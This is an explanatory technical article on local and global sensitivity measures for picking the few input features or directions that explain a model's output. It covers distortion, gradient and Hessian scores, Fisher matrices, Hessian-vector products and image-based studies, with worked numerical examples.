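# Local and global sensitivity measures for selecting the input features of an explanation

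## Explaining a model by a few inputs or directions

A sensitivity measure scores how strongly a model's output depends on one of its inputs. Sensitivity analysis, the study of such scores, developed in the 1970s and 1980s as computing power became available, and engineers, environmental modellers and economists now use it widely. Researchers who interpret machine-learning models built their own methods largely independently of this work, but Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that those methods are also a form of sensitivity analysis.

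Sensitivity scores can be used to choose which inputs to include in an explanation, since a model may have thousands of inputs and a person can take in only a handful. Local measures calculate the scores from derivatives at a single point, while global measures use the model's behaviour over the whole range of inputs it is likely to receive. The two methods can identify different inputs as important, sometimes completely different ones.

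### Features and directions

We can write the model as a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), and returns one number. For example, a bank's loan model might take forty numbers about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and years at the current address, and return a credit score. Each coordinate of the input x is called a feature. In an image model, the features are pixels. In a study of a neural network's interior, they can be activations, which are the intermediate numbers that one layer computes and later layers use.

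To explain a model by selection is to name a few features and claim that someone who knew only those could predict the output almost as well as someone who knew all of them. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation in similar but more general terms, as a simple, transparent model that closely approximates the complicated one over some region of inputs.

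Credit rules show why the list has to be short. A US lender that turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons, and according to the official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so the lender cannot choose reasons just because they sound plausible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) draws on social science research to report that people who ask for an explanation rarely want every cause and expect one or two key ones.

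The purpose also determines whether to look for the most important inputs or for those with little influence. Scholbeck and colleagues call the first task ranking and the second screening. A rejected applicant needs a ranking, while an engineer trimming a slow simulation needs screening to find inputs without influence, which can be held constant.

Some models have a simple structure that a short list of features can't capture. Suppose a loan model uses the salaries of two joint applicants, x₁ and x₂, only through their sum. The sum x₁ + x₂ then determines the score, though neither salary alone predicts it well. A fixed linear combination of features such as this sum is called a direction. A single feature is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.

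A function that depends on only one direction is called a ridge function. *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!* (2025) gives the standard form, g(w·x), where w holds the weights and g is any function of one variable. The name describes the shape of the graph, since the output is constant along every direction perpendicular to w. In the loan example, moving 5,000 of salary from one applicant to the other does not change the score. Functions that depend on a few directions are called multi-index models. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) traces them through several decades of statistics. Interest in them has revived because they offer a clean setting for studying whether learning methods discover low-dimensional structure by themselves.

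When an explanation uses several directions, only the space they span matters. For example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ together carry the same information as x₁ and x₂. In *Gradient-Based Dimension Reduction of Multivariate Vector-Valued Functions*, Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018) prove that the error of an approximation likewise depends only on which directions it ignores.

Directions can compress a model far better than features can, but they are harder to explain to a person. For example, a single direction can be a weighted sum of forty columns, which would be of little use in a rejection letter.

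### The input distribution and distortion

Whether a few features predict the output "almost as well" as all of them depends on the input distribution, which is the probability distribution over inputs for which the explanation should hold. For the loan model, it could cover everyone who applied last year, or only first-time buyers. Changing the distribution can change which features are needed, even if the model stays the same. For example, a past bankruptcy may lower an applicant's score by many points, but in a population where nobody has been bankrupt, that feature accounts for none of the differences between scores. Zahm and colleagues make the same point about directions, noting that the number needed depends on the variances and correlations of the inputs as well as on f.

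Let X be an input drawn at random from this distribution, and let Z stand for the selected features or directions of X. Distortion is the expected squared error that remains when the best possible predictor g sees Z alone:

D(Z) = the minimum over all functions g of E[(f(X) − g(Z))²]

Here E means the average over the input distribution. The predictor g can be arbitrarily complicated, so distortion measures what the selected quantities leave out and doesn't include error from a poorly chosen formula.

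The best g turns out to be a familiar object. Sort the applicants into groups whose members share the same value of Z. Within a group the scores still differ, because the unselected features differ, but g has to give the whole group one number, c. The average squared error in the group equals the variance of its scores plus the squared gap between c and the group's mean score. Nobody can reduce the variance, and setting c to the mean removes the gap. So the best predictor is the conditional mean, E[f(X) | Z], and what remains is the average variance within groups:

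D(Z) = E[Var(f(X) | Z)] = Var(f(X)) − Var(E[f(X) | Z])

The second equality is the law of total variance, which splits the output variance into a part between groups and a part within groups. Distortion is the part within groups, which the selection leaves unexplained. Dividing it by Var(f(X)) gives a share between 0 and 1.

Both steps are standard. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states the first as a lemma, with the conditional mean as the unique minimiser, and concludes that training a second model on only the selected features, with squared error as the loss, produces an estimate of that mean. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) carries out the variance calculation for a model that predicts a real-world label. The definition of distortion instead uses the model's own output as the target, so a selection can have zero distortion even if the model it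 explains is badly wrong about who repays.

For example, let f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The output then has variance 8. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁² + 1, since x₂ averages 0 and its square averages 1. That prediction has variance 2, so the distortion is 8 − 2 = 6, and three quarters of the variance is unexplained. By symmetry, x₂ alone gives the same distortion. The direction x₁ + x₂ reduces the distortion to 0, while x₁ − x₂ leaves it at 8 because, for these inputs, the difference is independent of the sum.

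The word "distortion" comes from information theory, where it refers to the loss in compressing a signal. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied it to explaining one prediction at a time in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. They hold the selected features of one input at their actual values, draw the rest at random, and take half the expected squared change in the output. They take half because the expected squared difference between two independent draws from the same group is twice the group's variance. If the features are independent and the random values come from the input distribution, averaging the single-input quantity over all inputs gives exactly D. If the features are correlated, this average can differ from D, because drawing the omitted features without regard to the selected ones can produce combinations that no real applicant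 has.

### Gradient, Hessian and eigenvectors

Distortion is an average over many inputs, whereas derivatives describe f near a single input. We can introduce the relevant derivatives using only the same function, (x₁ + x₂)².

The gradient at a point gives, for each feature, how fast the output changes as that feature alone increases. At the point (1, 0), the output is 1 and the gradient is (2, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.1 should therefore increase the output by about 0.2, to 1.2. The true value is 1.21, and the 0.01 difference comes from curvature, the change in the slope as x₁ increases.

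The Hessian records that curvature. It is the square table of second derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j increases. In the example all four entries equal 2. For a small step h away from x, the gradient and the Hessian H combine into the approximation

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + gradient·h + ½ hᵀHh

which for this function is exact, because the function is quadratic.

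Multiplying the Hessian by a vector usually changes the vector's direction, but an eigenvector stays on the same line and only changes in length. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the length changes, with a minus sign if the vector flips. Multiplying the example's Hessian by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The eigenvalue is also the curvature of f along its eigenvector, so the graph bends upwards along (1, 1) and is flat along (1, −1).

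At the origin, the gradient and the Hessian lead to very different conclusions. The gradient there is (0, 0), so both features would appear irrelevant in a ranking by gradient, even though the output rises to 4 at the point (1, 1). The Hessian at the origin correctly identifies the direction x₁ + x₂. For purely quadratic functions of independent standard normal inputs, Zahm and colleagues show that the best directions to keep are the eigenvectors of the Hessian whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and that the distortion is half the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues left out. Dropping x₁ + x₂ from the example therefore gives a distortion of ½ × 4² = 8, which is the whole variance and agrees with the direct calculation. However, a quadratic function has the same Hessian everywhere, and few models of interest are quadratic.

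### Two meanings of "local"

Writers on explanation use "local" and "global" for two different contrasts, which causes much confusion. The more common contrast is how many predictions the explanation covers. An answer to "Why was my loan rejected?" explains one output, and machine-learning researchers usually call it a local explanation. A global explanation in this sense describes how the model treats applicants in general.

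Local and global can also refer to how far the inputs move. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call a score local if it describes the effect of infinitesimally small changes around an input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline, such as zero. Their example is a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000, so the global measure ranks the first investment higher.

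Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues call their score global, but it concerns a single investor, so under the more common usage it is local. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts their terms and warns readers that other work defines them differently. Mucsányi and colleagues treat the number of predictions and the size of the change as independent axes, which seems the cleanest solution.

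| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Gradient or Hessian at that input | Integrated gradients; SHAP; replacing part of one image |
| Predictions in general | Squared gradients averaged over the input distribution | Distortion |

Integrated gradients and SHAP both belong in the upper right cell because each explains the prediction for a single input but depends on the model's behaviour far from that input. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features.

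The terms "local measure" and "global measure" are best used only for how a score is calculated. A local measure uses derivatives at one input, while a global measure uses the whole input distribution. In sensitivity analysis, Scholbeck and colleagues likewise describe the local kind as the study of one location and the global kind as treating the inputs as random variables. Either kind of measure can be used to explain one prediction or many. An analyst can compute a gradient for one typical applicant and apply the resulting ranking to everybody, or rank features over all applicants and quote the top four to one of them. An explanation of one output is a single-prediction explanation, whichever kind of measure it uses.

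### The cost of testing everything

Computing the distortion of every possible selection and keeping the best one quickly becomes impractical. There are 27,405 ways to choose four features out of thirty and about 41 billion ways to choose four out of a thousand, and each selection needs its own average over many inputs. A better search method does not solve the problem in general, since Macdonald and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately smallest adequate set for one prediction is computationally hard.

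Testing features one at a time takes less computation but is still slow, because it requires at least one run of the model per feature. Ancona and colleagues note that such tests can take hours for a single image. They can also miss features that matter jointly. For example, the dark centre of a handwritten zero may be important evidence for an image classifier, but turning one dark pixel white hardly affects the score while many other dark pixels remain. The same problems arise inside a neural network, where the candidates are internal components instead of pixels or columns.

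Derivatives avoid most of this computation. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that one forward pass and one backward pass through a network give the slope for every feature, however many there are.

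## Selecting directions from derivatives at one input

The simplest local measure, gradient sensitivity, ranks features by the size of their slopes. Adding the Hessian also brings in directions along which the slope is zero but the output curves. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an input x, such as one applicant's record, and one number that the model computes from it, such as the credit score.
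2. Compute the gradient of that number at x.
3. Compute the Hessian eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
4. Score these eigenvectors, along with the gradient's own direction, by the prediction error that would result from ignoring them.
5. Keep the few directions that would cost the most to ignore.

The score in step 4 needs one more ingredient besides the derivatives, which is the size of the changes that the explanation should cover.

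### The cost of ignoring a direction

Let the input move from x to x + h, where the components of h are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The distribution of x + h replaces the input distribution, so the distortion is measured over inputs near x.

In the second-order approximation, the Hessian term ½hᵀHh mixes features, because the effect of changing one can depend on another. Describing h by its components along the Hessian's eigenvectors removes the mixing. The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. Write hᵢ for the component of h along eigenvector i, gᵢ for the component of the gradient and λᵢ for the eigenvalue. The approximation becomes a sum with one term per eigenvector:

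f(x + h) − f(x) ≈ Σ (gᵢhᵢ + ½λᵢhᵢ²)

Rotating independent normal perturbations with standard deviation s doesn't change their joint distribution, so the hᵢ are also independent with standard deviation s. The terms in the sum are therefore independent, and their variances add.

The variance of a single term has two parts. The linear part gᵢhᵢ has variance s²gᵢ². Since hᵢ² has variance 2s⁴, the quadratic part has variance ¼λᵢ² × 2s⁴ = ½s⁴λᵢ². The covariance between them is zero because it depends on the average of hᵢ³, in which positive and negative values cancel. As before, the best prediction without hᵢ is the term's average, so its variance remains as error:

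cost of omitting eigenvector i = s²gᵢ² + ½s⁴λᵢ²

The distortion of a selection is the sum of these contributions over the omitted eigenvectors. For the function (x₁ + x₂)² at the point (1, 0), the direction x₁ + x₂ has a gradient component of 2√2 and an eigenvalue of 4, so omitting it adds 8s² + 8s⁴ to the distortion. At the origin the gradient is zero, which leaves 8s⁴, or the distortion of 8 found earlier when s = 1.

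The formula squares the eigenvalue, so its sign does not affect the error from discarding a direction. That error is 4.5s⁴ for an eigenvalue of −3 and only 2s⁴ for an eigenvalue of 2. Many software routines sort eigenvalues from lowest to highest, and an analyst who keeps only the highest would discard the more important direction in this example.

The ranking also depends on s. For example, at the origin, the function a + 2b² has gradient component 1 and Hessian eigenvalue 0 along a, and gradient component 0 and eigenvalue 4 along b. Omitting a produces an error of s² and omitting b produces an error of 8s⁴, so a ranks higher when s is below about 0.35 and b ranks higher when s is above it.

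| s | Cost of omitting A | Cost of omitting B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |

The two scores are equal when s² = 1/8, or s ≈ 0.35. A matters more when s is smaller than this, and B when it is larger. As s approaches zero, the gradient term dominates wherever the gradient is nonzero, so gradient sensitivity is the limiting case of the score. The derivatives don't determine s, so an analyst has to choose it to suit the purpose of the explanation. For example, s could be the typical error in a reported income or the size of the changes an applicant could make within a year.

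### Gradient directions and single features

Eigenvectors make the costs add up, but they are not always the best directions to keep. For any direction u of length 1, keeping u alone explains a variance of

s²(g·u)² + ½s⁴(uᵀHu)²

where g·u is the slope along u and uᵀHu is the curvature. Suppose there are two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 0.1 and −0.1, the gradient has component 1 along each, and s = 1. The total variance is 2.01, and keeping either eigenvector explains only half of it. The gradient itself points midway between them. Its direction has slope √2 and no curvature, so keeping it explains 2 and leaves a distortion of only 0.01.

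Step 4 therefore includes the gradient's direction as a candidate. This also lets the selection include directions like A, which a search for leading eigenvectors would miss because their eigenvalue is zero. However, the gradient's direction generally overlaps with the eigenvectors, so adding their separate scores would count some of the variance twice. To score them together, let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the selected directions. The variance explained by the selection is s² times the squared length of Qᵀg, plus ½s⁴ times the sum of the squared entries of QᵀHQ.

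Single features have the same problem. For the product x₁x₂ at the origin, both slopes are zero and the variance is s⁴. Omitting x₁, x₂ or both removes all of this variance, because neither feature explains any variance without the other. The eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have eigenvalues 1 and −1, so omitting either direction removes ½s⁴, and the two losses sum to the s⁴ removed by omitting both.

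In general, omitting feature i while keeping all the others costs

s²gᵢ² + ½s⁴(Hᵢᵢ² + 2 Σ Hᵢⱼ²)

where gᵢ is now the slope for that feature and the sum covers every other feature j. The entries Hᵢⱼ off the diagonal record interactions. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the usual heatmaps of important pixels leave this information out, so a viewer cannot tell whether two pixels matter separately or only together.

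### Inputs with unequal variances

The derivation assumed that every feature varies by the same amount, which is rarely true of a table of applicants. Suppose the curvature of the credit score is 1 for income and 4 for years at the current address, with no interaction and no slope. If both features have standard deviation 1, income contributes 0.5 and years at the address contributes 8. If the standard deviation of income is 3 instead, income contributes 40.5 and years at the address still contributes 8, so the ranking reverses.

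Perturbations with different standard deviations can be rescaled by dividing each hᵢ by its standard deviation σᵢ, so that zᵢ = hᵢ/σᵢ has variance 1. This multiplies each gradient entry by σᵢ and each Hessian entry by σᵢσⱼ, and the score then applies with s = 1. The rescaling also makes the result independent of the features' units. Without it, recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would multiply the second derivative with respect to income by a million. For correlated features, Lᵀg and LᵀHL replace g and H, where L is a matrix for which LLᵀ is the covariance matrix.

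The eigenvectors of the rescaled Hessian give weights on the rescaled variables z, not on the original features. For (x₁ + x₂)², where the salaries x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations 3 and 1, the rescaled Hessian has entries 18, 6, 6 and 2. Its leading eigenvector points along (3, 1), with eigenvalue 20. Since 3z₁ + z₂ equals h₁ + h₂, the direction to report is still the unweighted sum of the salaries.

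### Output Hessians, loss Hessians and Fisher matrices

Researchers use three different matrices to find sensitive directions, and the three can give different answers for the same network and input.

The Hessian of an output, which is the matrix in the derivation above, describes how one score curves. For many neural networks it is useless without modification. A ReLU network applies the function max(0, z) to its activations, so its output is piecewise linear and every second derivative is zero within each piece.

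A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and its Hessian describes its curvature. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The softmax and the logarithm are both nonlinear, so the loss has a nonzero Hessian even in a ReLU network. Computing the loss also requires a label, and an analyst explaining a prediction can use the predicted class.

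By the chain rule, the loss Hessian splits into two parts:

JᵀCJ + Σ (slope of the loss for logit k) × (Hessian of logit k)

J is the Jacobian, the table of first derivatives with one row per logit, and C is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. The first part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, uses only first derivatives of the network. In a ReLU network the second part is zero, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the loss Hessian.

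The Fisher information matrix measures how easily an observer could detect a small change in the input from noisy outputs. For cross-entropy and the class probabilities, it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, show that it reduces to JᵀJ if the outputs are the model's values plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. Its eigenvalues are never negative. To first order, omitting an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue μ produces a squared error of s²μ, summed over all outputs. If the model has only one output, the gradient is the only eigenvector of JᵀJ with a nonzero eigenvalue, so the matrix provides no information beyond gradient sensitivity.

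| Matrix | Derivatives of the network | Sign of eigenvalues | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output Hessian | Second | Either | Curvature of one score |
| Loss Hessian | First and second | Either, but never negative for ReLU networks with cross-entropy | Curvature of the penalty for one label |
| Fisher or Gauss-Newton | First | Never negative for these losses | Sensitivity of many outputs together |

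### Hessian-vector products

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the Hessian has about 23 billion entries. But finding its leading eigenvectors only requires a way to multiply the Hessian by a vector, not the whole matrix.

The Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v. It is also the gradient of the slope along v, which automatic differentiation can compute exactly. For example, the slope of (x₁ + x₂)² along (1, 1) is 4(x₁ + x₂), and the gradient of that slope is (4, 4). This is the product of the Hessian with (1, 1), obtained without computing the Hessian itself.

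*How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues) compares three ways of ordering the two differentiations. The first computes the gradient by the usual backward pass, then differentiates it along v in a forward pass. The second differentiates along v before running the backward pass. The third uses two backward passes, which requires more memory. In theory, all three take about four times as much computation as evaluating the function, or twice as much as computing a gradient.

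The benchmarks in their post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, are close to this. On an Nvidia A100 processor, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library for an image network (ResNet34), a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, possibly because the relevant functions were new and could not yet be compiled. These tests took derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but the same operations work for its inputs.

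Power iteration uses such products to find an eigenvector. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component along eigenvector i by λᵢ, so the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue comes to dominate. If the two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 1, ten steps increase the ratio between their components by a factor of about a million. If they are 1 and −1, as for x₁x₂, the method does not converge. Removing the components along the eigenvectors already found and starting again gives further eigenvectors. Lanczos's algorithm, which Dagréou and colleagues also describe, combines the results of successive products to estimate several eigenvalues at once, both positive and negative.

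The same approach works for the Fisher matrix, with a forward pass to compute Jv and a backward pass to multiply the result by Jᵀ. A tutorial for plenoptic, a software library for vision research, applies it to a network with 49,152 inputs. It also includes a small linear model with 25 inputs, 10 outputs and a known exact answer. Power iteration found the correct leading eigenvector for this model, but its last eigenvector differed from the exact one. At least fifteen directions in the model have no effect on the output, and any combination of them is an equally valid last eigenvector. Leading eigenvectors with tied eigenvalues are ambiguous in the same way. Only the space they span is meaningful, so an explanation should not interpret a single vector in it.

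### Confident classifiers

Whether the Hessian adds anything to the gradient depends on the model. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that the Hessian adds almost nothing for the loss of a confident ReLU classifier with many classes.

Let p be the list of class probabilities, let y be 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, and let the columns of W be the gradients of the logits. The gradient of the loss is W(p − y), and its Hessian is

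H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Suppose that there are c classes and that each class other than the predicted one has the same tiny probability ε. Ignoring terms in ε², the matrix in the middle has one eigenvalue of cε, with eigenvector (1 − c, 1, …, 1). It has c − 2 eigenvalues of ε and one of zero. The vector p − y is also a multiple of (1 − c, 1, …, 1), so the gradient lies along the dominant direction. Keeping only the dominant part gives

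H ≈ ggᵀ / (ε(c − 1))

This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector is the gradient. With 1,000 classes, the square root of the sum of the squared discarded eigenvalues is about 3% of the leading eigenvalue.

The proof depends on the other classes sharing the remaining probability equally. If just two other classes split it evenly, the middle matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues in the ratio 3 to 1, however many classes the model has. The second direction separates those two classes, and the gradient doesn't contain it. Multiplying by W can also enlarge a minor direction. But in simulations with random W, Singla and colleagues found that the approximation improved quickly with more classes and greater confidence. For a ReLU model with only two classes, such as "repays" and "defaults", the result is exact at any confidence, because the loss depends only on the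 difference between the two logits.

Singla and colleagues then compared explanations of 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the ResNet-50 network. For each image, they computed one map of important pixels from the gradient and another from the gradient and Hessian. They scaled the maps to the same overall magnitude and measured the difference between them. The maps were nearly identical for confident predictions and differed substantially for uncertain ones. SE-ResNet-50, a second network with smooth units, showed a similar pattern, although the proof doesn't cover it.

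This experiment measured how much the two maps agreed, but did not determine which was right when they disagreed. The researchers conjectured that the second-order map is more faithful at low confidence. The result is also of little use for judging output Hessians. In a ReLU network, all the curvature of the loss at a given input comes from the softmax and cross-entropy, so the loss Hessian contains no information about how a logit's slope changes outside the linear region containing that input.

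### Finding groups of pixels with H-Sets

In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) instead used the Hessian of a logit to find groups of pixels that jointly affect an image classifier. They first replaced the ReLU function with a smooth approximation so that second derivatives exist. They rejected the smoothing used in Integrated Hessians, an earlier method for measuring interactions, because it produced noisy patterns.

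The method divides the photograph into regions with Segment Anything, an image-segmentation model. Within a region, it starts a group from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score, computes that pixel's row of the Hessian, and adds every pixel whose entry exceeds 0.5. It repeats the search from the added pixels until the group reaches 2,000 pixels for ImageNet, or 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The threshold applies to the signed value, so a strongly negative interaction does not add a pixel, although the second-order score would weight it the same as a positive one.

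The method uses the Hessian only to form the groups. It scores them by averaging slopes along a path, much as integrated gradients does, because second derivatives can vanish at a saturated input, where the output is locally flat.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the results on four networks and both image collections, using 1,000 correctly classified images. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and records how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Higher scores indicate greater faithfulness. The comparison included both methods from Singla and colleagues.

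| Method | ROAD, ImageNet | ROAD, CUB | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.06–0.30 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.08–0.27 |
| Singla and colleagues, gradient only | 0.12–0.26 | 0.40–0.51 | 0.03–0.17 |
| Singla and colleagues, with Hessian | 0.12–0.26 | 0.40–0.51 | 1.3–16 |
| H-Sets | 0.26–0.38 | 0.60–0.65 | 16–46 |

H-Sets had the highest ROAD score in all eight combinations of network and image collection. Singla and colleagues' two methods had the same scores to two decimal places in all eight, although the version with the Hessian took 13 to 123 times as long. This fits their theorem, since the networks probably made few uncertain predictions on correctly classified images.

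It is less clear how much of the advantage of H-Sets comes from the Hessian. Changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly affected the ROAD score, which stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 on one network. Choosing the starting pixels at random reduced the score from 0.65 to 0.50 for the VGG16 network on CUB. To isolate the Hessian's contribution, an experiment would need to keep the same starting pixels and regions but fill the groups another way, for example with neighbouring pixels.

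### Fisher eigenvectors as image changes

In vision research, people can test Fisher eigenvectors more directly by looking at them. Each eigenvector of the Fisher matrix is a pattern of pixel changes that can be added to the photograph. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue changes the model's internal response the most for its size, and the one with the smallest changes it the least. Berardino and colleagues call these patterns eigen-distortions, a term unrelated to distortion in the sense of prediction error. If a model resembles human vision, people should notice the first pattern easily and the second only when it is very strong.

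Berardino and colleagues computed both patterns for six photographs. In each trial, an observer saw the original and an altered version for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials per pattern at varying strengths, the researchers estimated the observer's threshold, the strength at which the observer chose correctly 75% of the time. A large ratio between the thresholds for the two patterns indicates a good match with human vision.

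The first experiment, with 10 observers, examined layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. Its early layers matched human sensitivity better than its deep ones. The second, with 19 observers, compared models trained on human ratings of image quality. A generic network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with ratings not used in training, and a 12-parameter model based on the early visual system had a correlation of 0.82. On the eigen-distortion test, however, the small model did far better than the generic network, which did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16.

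The models therefore gave similar predictions over a broad set of images but had very different sensitive directions around a single image. An analyst can't infer a model's leading local directions from its overall accuracy, or from the directions of another model that performs equally well. The human results don't test whether the eigenvectors describe the model itself correctly, which they do by construction for small enough changes.

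Eigen-distortions require two patterns per model, which makes experiments with many models slow. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one pair of patterns to separate all the models. The method computes the log ratio of each model's sensitivities to the two patterns, and chooses the pair for which this log ratio varies most across models. Four models of early vision would need eight eigen-distortions but only two principal distortions.

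For 100 ImageNet photographs, the principal distortions consistently separated the networks AlexNet and ResNet50. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. The difference reappeared in three newly trained copies of each network, and it persisted when Feather and colleagues included versions trained on images with altered textures. When they added versions trained to resist adversarial examples, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors, the distortions separated networks by training method instead of architecture. The researchers did not test human observers, so it is still unknown which of these sensitivities people share.

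Both methods compute their directions separately for each photograph. According to the plenoptic tutorial, only a fully linear model is certain to have the same eigenvectors at every input. A direction found at one input may therefore not apply at others, so some methods average derivatives over many inputs.

### The case for local measures

The most obvious advantage is speed. Singla and colleagues used ten power iterations in their ImageNet experiments. Each iteration takes as long as computing two to three gradients, so ten take as long as 20 to 30 gradients. Testing the pixel values of a 224-by-224 photograph one at a time takes more than 150,000 runs of the model.

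Local measures also leave fewer choices to the analyst. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and no input is obviously neutral for a loan application. Resampling methods need a rule for filling in the omitted features. A gradient or Hessian requires only the model, the input and the output to be explained. Computing the score also requires the size of the changes, and two analysts who agree on all four will get the same scores.

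Many questions are about small changes, such as what would happen if an applicant's debt were slightly lower, or how measurement error affects a simulation. In these cases the change in the prediction is what needs explaining, so Samek and Müller's objection that gradient sensitivity explains the change and not the prediction itself does not apply. They also warn that the slopes of deep networks can fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs, so a single gradient may cover only a very narrow range of changes. Averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood reduces this problem.

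For a smooth function, the error of the second-order approximation shrinks with the cube of the distance from x. For a ReLU network, the approximation of a logit is exact until the input crosses a crease. In both cases the local score is reliable for small enough changes, but how small they must be depends on the function. For example, sin(x) has slope 1 and no curvature at x = 0, so for input changes with standard deviation s, the score predicts an output variance of s². At s = 0.1 the prediction is 0.01 and the true variance is 0.0099, but at s = 1 the prediction is 1 and the true variance is 0.43.

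## When distant inputs cause most of the distortion

In the sine example, the local score overstates a feature's effect once the changes are large. A local score can also understate an effect, and can even be zero for the feature that matters most, when the model is flat around the chosen input but changes sharply at inputs further away.

### A feature with no local effect

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal features, and let

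f = ½x₁² + h(x₂)

where h is 0 while |x₂| is below 1.95, rises in a straight line to 10 as |x₂| goes from 1.95 to 2.05, and stays at 10 beyond that. For example, f could be the running cost of a machine, and x₂ the temperature of a part that fails when it gets too hot or too cold.

At the origin, which is the average input, both slopes are zero. The Hessian has eigenvalue 1 along x₁ and 0 along x₂. With s = 1, the local score is ½ × 1² = 0.5 for omitting x₁ and 0 for omitting x₂, so an analyst with room for one feature would keep x₁.

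The true distortion from omitting a feature is the variance of that feature's term, because f is a sum of two independent terms. The variance of ½x₁² is 0.5, so the local score is exactly right for x₁. The mean of h is 0.456 and the mean of h² is 4.379, so the variance of h is 4.379 − 0.456² ≈ 4.17.

| Feature kept | Distortion predicted at the origin | Actual distortion | Share of variance unexplained |
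|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 4.17 | 89% |
| x₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11% |

Only 5.1% of inputs have |x₂| above 1.95, yet they produce the whole effect of x₂. Without them h would be constant.

Taking the derivatives at a different input rarely helps. The slope of h is nonzero only on the two ramps, which contain 1.1% of inputs. At x₂ = 3, the part has already failed and h is flat again, so the local score for x₂ is still zero. On a ramp, the slope is 100 or −100, and the local score with s = 1 is 10,000, about 2,400 times the true distortion from omitting x₂.

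### Probability times squared change

Distortion is an average, so we can split it by region. Each region contributes its probability multiplied by the mean squared error within it. If the analyst keeps x₁, the best prediction is ½x₁² + 0.456, and the error comes from three regions:

| Region | Probability | Mean squared error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x₂\| below 1.95 | 94.9% | 0.21 | 0.197 |
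| \|x₂\| from 1.95 to 2.05 | 1.1% | 27.5 | 0.297 |
| \|x₂\| above 2.05 | 4.0% | 91.1 | 3.677 |

The 5.1% of inputs in the last two rows contribute 95% of the distortion. The common inputs contribute the rest, but only because the rare ones raise the average prediction to 0.456 above the correct value for common inputs.

A simple formula covers the general case. Suppose a feature acts independently of the others and adds an amount Δ to the output for a share p of inputs. Its average effect is pΔ and its average squared effect is pΔ², so omitting it costs

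pΔ² − (pΔ)² = p(1 − p)Δ²

which is close to pΔ² when p is small. If the change is twice as large, it can be about four times as rare and still cost the same. The next table shows how large Δ must be to match the 0.5 that x₁ contributes.

| Share of inputs affected | Change needed to match x₁ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 22.4 |

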